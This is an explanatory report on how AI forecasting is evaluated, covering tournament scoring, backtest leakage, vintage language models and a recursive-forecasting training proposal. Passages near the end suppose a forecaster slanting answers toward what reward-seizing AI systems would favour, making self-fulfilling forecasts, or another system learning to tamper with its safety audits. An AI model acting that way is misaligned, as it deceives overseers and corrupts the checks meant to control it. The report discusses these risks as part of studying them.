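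A tournament win is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because entrants who exaggerate their confidence have a better chance of coming first than those who report their true estimates. Someone who gives each side a 50% chance of winning an election can make every related forecast as if one side were certain to win, and will get an excellent score half the time. Among hundreds of entrants, a few who gamble this way will probably finish near the top. Gambling is less likely to explain AI systems taking three of the top five places, although systems built on the same few models may make the same bets. The blogger behind Telling the Future, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes recent tournaments as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

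The Metaculus Cup lasts four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting over periods of years, but Hindustan Times notes that good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this rigorously.

AI systems will still answer longer-range questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the company FutureSearch gives a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and gave sensible reasons, such as the large number of viruses that cause colds and the limited time for clinical trials, but nobody can score the forecast until 2040.

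### Forecasts about policies

A government would rather know what will happen if it adopts a policy than what will happen overall. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on them.

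Even an accurate conditional forecast can be confounded, as with the mask mandates in the pandemic study. Developers can try to remove the confounding by having an AI system forecast the outcome for many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the policy. A system can work through a thousand combinations, which no human panel would have time to do. But the comparison can still be confounded by circumstances the system didn't consider, and nobody can check it against what would have happened under a different policy.

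The institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay from that point many times. This lets them compare outcomes with and without the decision, which is impossible for a real country. A forecaster that confuses correlation with causation in the game would probably do so elsewhere, but doing well in the game would be only weak evidence that it could forecast the effects of a real policy such as pension reform.

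### Backtests and leaks

In a backtest, a tester gives a model only what people knew at some past date and asks it about events between then and now. The tester already knows the answers, so they can score the forecasts immediately. Forecasting companies use backtests to try out changes to their systems, running each version on the same questions. They couldn't reuse questions this way with human forecasters, who would remember the answers.

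A backtest is misleading if the answer is somehow available to the model, a problem researchers call leakage. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example in which the choice of question leaks the answer. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 can use this question because the answer is already known to be "no". But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so "yes" couldn't have been confirmed by 2025. A model that has the 2025 test date can use it to rule out "yes" without any information about the Queen's health.

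To prevent this, testers should use only questions whose answers would be known by now whatever the outcome. This rule would exclude a 2023 question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that for at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set and 10% of those in another, the answer could be inferred from the fact that the question had already been resolved.

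Search engines can also leak information from after the cutoff date. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, the top results were about American politics, including an article on how the Electoral College works. Few people would have connected that date with American politics before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. One result had the wrong date. The other may have been a genuine old page that ranked highly because the search engine had learned from later events.

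The most serious problem for long-range backtests is that the model's training data can include the outcomes. A current model asked to forecast 2020 as seen from 1995 has already been trained on text about the pandemic. Hiding recent articles from it doesn't remove what it learned in training. Developers state a training cutoff date, but it is only approximate. Paleka and colleagues recommend treating the model's release date as the cutoff instead, which is safe but leaves only months of usable questions for the newest models.

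A model trained on past questions can also memorise the events they cover. Suppose a developer takes a model whose training data ends in 1995 and trains it on questions that resolved in each year from 1996 to 2020. If the questions come in random order, the model may learn who won an election before it has to forecast the primaries. Putting them in date order avoids this, but by the time the model reaches 2020, it has learned much of what happened up to 2019 from the answers to earlier questions, so it is training on one-year forecasts rather than 25-year ones. Paleka and colleagues want a way to stop models memorising events while they learn to forecast, but don't have one.

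### Models that have read only old text

A language model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier can forecast the 1950s, and a tester can score its answers the same day because the outcomes are already known. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, calls these "vintage" models. *Vintage Large Language Models* proposes, for example, training one on text up to 2019 and using its forecasts of the next five years to compare ways of turning a language model into a forecaster.

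Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English books, newspapers, patents and other texts from before 1931. They then measured how surprising it found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The measure is

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes.

Talkie's surprise at event descriptions, measured in bits per byte, rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. At one bit per byte, the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2^−100, and at 1.2 bits per byte the probability is about a million times lower.

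*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The paper's own model, TypewriterLM, was trained on text up to 1913. Its surprise began to rise around its cutoff, as did that of two other vintage models, while a modern model's stayed roughly level throughout.

This shows that the cutoffs mostly worked, but it isn't a test of forecasting. A model with a 1913 cutoff may assign a low probability to a description of a television broadcast because of the words in it, whether or not the model could have predicted anything like television. The measure also covers only events that happened. To score forecasts, researchers would need the model's probabilities for events that did and didn't happen, described in words that a reader of the time would understand. Neither team has published such scores. Levine and colleagues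 plan to measure how forecasts get worse at longer horizons, and Luo and colleagues mention forecasting as a possible future use.

Collections of old text also leak later information into models. Talkie's output includes some details of the Second World War and of the division of Germany afterwards, yet it also expresses doubt that there will be a second world war, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Leaked knowledge may therefore affect some answers and not others, which would make it hard to correct for. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to errors in library records. The records dated some journal volumes by the journal's first issue, so volumes from after 1913 got past the filter.

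When Luo and colleagues asked about events after each model's cutoff, no model correctly described and dated more than 0.1% of them. But the models also did poorly on events before their cutoffs. Talkie correctly described and dated 34.5% of these, and TypewriterLM only 6.2%. A more capable model might reproduce more of the post-cutoff information that leaked into its training text.

Weak models also forecast poorly. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough old text exists to train a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT. Lu cites earlier tests in which GPT-3.5 forecast worse than someone who always answers 50%. Training on resolved questions might improve a vintage model, as it improved Qwen3, but bad long-range forecasts from such a model would be weak evidence about what a current model could do.

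Another limit is that the answers to questions about the same period are not independent. A tester can ask thousands of questions about 1913 to 1943, but two world wars and a depression would influence many of the answers. Using models with different training cutoffs helps. One research group has trained models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and others have trained models for each year from 2000 to 2024. But 30-year forecasts from cutoffs a few years apart would mostly cover the same events, and only three separate 30-year periods fit between 1913 and 2026.

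Vintage models could also let researchers check some theoretical work against known results. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can arrive at ideas that came after its cutoff, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be impressive, but failure would be harder to interpret because the model might have proposed a good idea that nobody has ever tried.

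### A chain of short forecasts

A developer who rewards forecasts only when they resolve within a month may get a model that forecasts those questions as well as it can but gives answers to later ones that merely look good. In April 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a proposal for getting such a model to apply its ability to longer-range questions. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun suggests having the model predict its own next forecast.

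Suppose a developer asks a model about a candidate in an election on 7 November. In August, the model predicts the probability it will give in September. In September, it predicts the probability it will give in October. In October, it gives the probability that the candidate will win the election. Its answers are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, in that order, and the candidate wins.

| Date | Forecast | Compared with | Squared error |
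|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0.60 | September's forecast, 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 7 September | 0.70 | October's forecast, 0.55 | 0.0225 |
| 7 October | 0.55 | The outcome, 1 | 0.2025 |

The developer scores each forecast a month later, and uses the election result only for October's. Scoring the August forecast against the result would have given an error of 0.16, but the developer would have had to wait three months for that score.

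September's forecast was closer to the truth than October's, but it lost points for disagreeing with October's. This penalty doesn't discourage honest forecasting, because the information behind October's forecast isn't available in September. To minimise its expected squared error, the model should give the average of the forecasts it might make next. Suppose good polls would lead it to forecast 0.85 in October and bad polls 0.55, and each is equally likely. Its best forecast in September is 0.70. If 0.85 and 0.55 are the right probabilities given those polls, 0.70 is also the right probability of a win given the information available in September. The same argument applies to August, so honest forecasting is the best strategy at every step, as long as the model expects its later forecasts to be honest.

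The same chain could have yearly links. A forecast made in 2026 about 2056 would be scored in 2027, and only the forecast made in 2055 would be scored against the outcome.

### Temporal difference learning

Recursive forecasting closely resembles temporal difference learning, an established method in reinforcement learning that adjusts an early estimate towards a later one. Its update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

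V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, s, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation, s′. The reward received between the two is r, γ gives later rewards less weight, and the learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment.

In the election example, V(s) is August's forecast of 0.60 and V(s′) is September's 0.70. No outcome arrives between them, so r is 0, and γ is 1 because the developer doesn't discount. With a learning rate of 0.5, the August estimate moves to

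0.60 + 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.65.

Outcomes take many rounds to affect the earliest forecasts. In the simplest version of the method, the first election changes only the October estimate. If a similar election follows, the September estimate moves towards the new October one, and the August estimate isn't affected until the third election. In a chain with 30 links, it would take 30 rounds for the outcome to affect the earliest estimate. A language model might need fewer, since it can apply what it learns about one link to the others.

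Arun intends recursive forecasting mainly to give a model an incentive to use the forecasting ability it already has, whereas temporal difference learning teaches a system to make better estimates. If the model understands the scheme and acts to get the reward, it might give its best long-range forecasts before any training on them.

Small biases can add up along the chain. Suppose the model has an optimistic bias and adds 0.02 to its prediction of its own next forecast. October's forecast is then 0.02 too high, September's 0.04 and August's 0.06. With 30 yearly links, the first forecast would be 0.60 too high, provided that didn't push it above 1. Arun notes that a bias grows linearly like this when the reward is a Brier score, but can grow exponentially with a logarithmic score.

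Training should correct the bias, because each forecast is slightly higher, on average, than the next one. But an average difference of 0.02 is hard to see on a single question. If forecasts typically move by 0.1 from one link to the next, the two-standard-error test from earlier in the report requires 100 independent questions to detect a difference that small.

### When the chain works

Arun reports no experiments. The argument for recursive forecasting depends on several conditions, most importantly a trustworthy outcome at the end. Without one, a model could answer 0.5 every year and get a perfect score, since each forecast would match the next. So someone must still be running the scheme in 2056, and the model must predict in 2026 that this will happen.

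The scheme also depends on measuring the outcome well. Suppose a developer asks which method will best detect dangerous AI behaviour, and tests the methods on models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous. The forecaster then has an incentive to favour a method that will do well on those models, even if it misses real danger. If AI systems might take control of the rewards before the question resolves, the forecaster also has an incentive to give the answer those systems would reward. Arun therefore recommends the scheme mainly for events that will resolve well before such a takeover could happen.

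The need for a trustworthy outcome also rules out claims about a policy's effects, which never resolve.

The forecast also shouldn't affect the event. In Arun's example, several AI companies ask whether their competitors will stay cautious over the next six months. The system forecasts that they will speed up. Each company sees this and speeds up, which makes the forecast correct. Rewarding a model for accuracy therefore gives it an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Any forecasting system has this problem, but it could be worse for thirty-year forecasts if governments plan around them.

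Developers also shouldn't train another AI system to get favorable forecasts. Suppose they reward a new system whenever the forecaster predicts that the system will pass its safety audits for years. The new system could learn to tamper with the audits, and the forecaster would correctly predict that it would pass.

Finally, the model has to expect the developer to carry out the scheme. If it treats the question as only a test and expects nobody to compare its August answer with its September one, it has no incentive to forecast well. A developer can build trust by keeping similar promises, which is easier over three months than thirty years. Arun adds that the scheme might work almost as well if the model expects a reward only some of the time.

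Even if all these conditions hold, the scheme can't give a model skill it lacks. It also assumes that the model mainly optimizes for rewards that arrive soon. A model that optimized for pleasing the person asking would still give pleasing answers.

### Whether short-range skill carries over

Some parts of forecasting are much the same at any horizon. If a model has learned to look for base rates, multiply the probabilities of several necessary steps, and avoid giving 95% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, those skills should also help it forecast events in 2056. In Chandak and colleagues' experiment, training on news questions also improved the model's calibration on tests of factual knowledge and science, so at least calibration carried over to very different questions.

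Research on people gives some further support. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The nuclear proliferation forecasts covered 25 years, about 30 times as long, but the specialists who made them used expert knowledge and were not selected for their short-range scores. The persuasion tournament found no link between people's short-range accuracy and their views about 2100, which leaves open whose views are right.

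Much of what makes AI systems good at short-range questions won't help with long-range ones. Telling the Future describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Questions about 2056 have no equivalent sources. In Chandak and colleagues' tests, giving models recent news extracts raised their accuracy by 9–18%. Paleka and colleagues warn that models can find and copy human forecasts for many popular questions. A model that relied on recent news and other people's forecasts could do very well in the Metaculus Cup but be of little use on a thirty-year question.

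Errors that matter over decades can also have little effect on short-range scores. Suppose a kind of regime has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, or about 0.43% each month. If a model estimates the monthly risk at 0.1%, its expected Brier score on each one-month question is only about 0.00001 worse, and a tester would need more than 6,000 independent questions to detect the error. But extending the model's monthly estimate to 25 years gives a 26% chance of collapse, when the true chance is 72%. Training on one-month questions provides almost no signal to correct this error.

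AI progress may be a case where good short-range methods fail. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, that year. Forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust slightly, which works well when next month resembles last month. People who reasoned about AI from a broad theory, such as that more computing power reliably produces more capable models, did better. As in the persuasion tournament, these misses may share one cause, so they don't prove that the usual method fails over long horizons in general. But many subjects could change as much over thirty years as AI has since 2022.

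Researchers could test transfer with the models whose training data stops at a particular year. They could take a model whose data ends in 2005, train one copy on questions that resolved in 2006, and leave another copy as it was. Both copies would then forecast events in 2025. If the training improved one-year forecasts but not twenty-year ones, the short-range skill didn't transfer. The test would take days instead of decades. But it would cover only one twenty-year period, with one financial crisis and one pandemic, so researchers would have to repeat it with other starting years before trusting the result.
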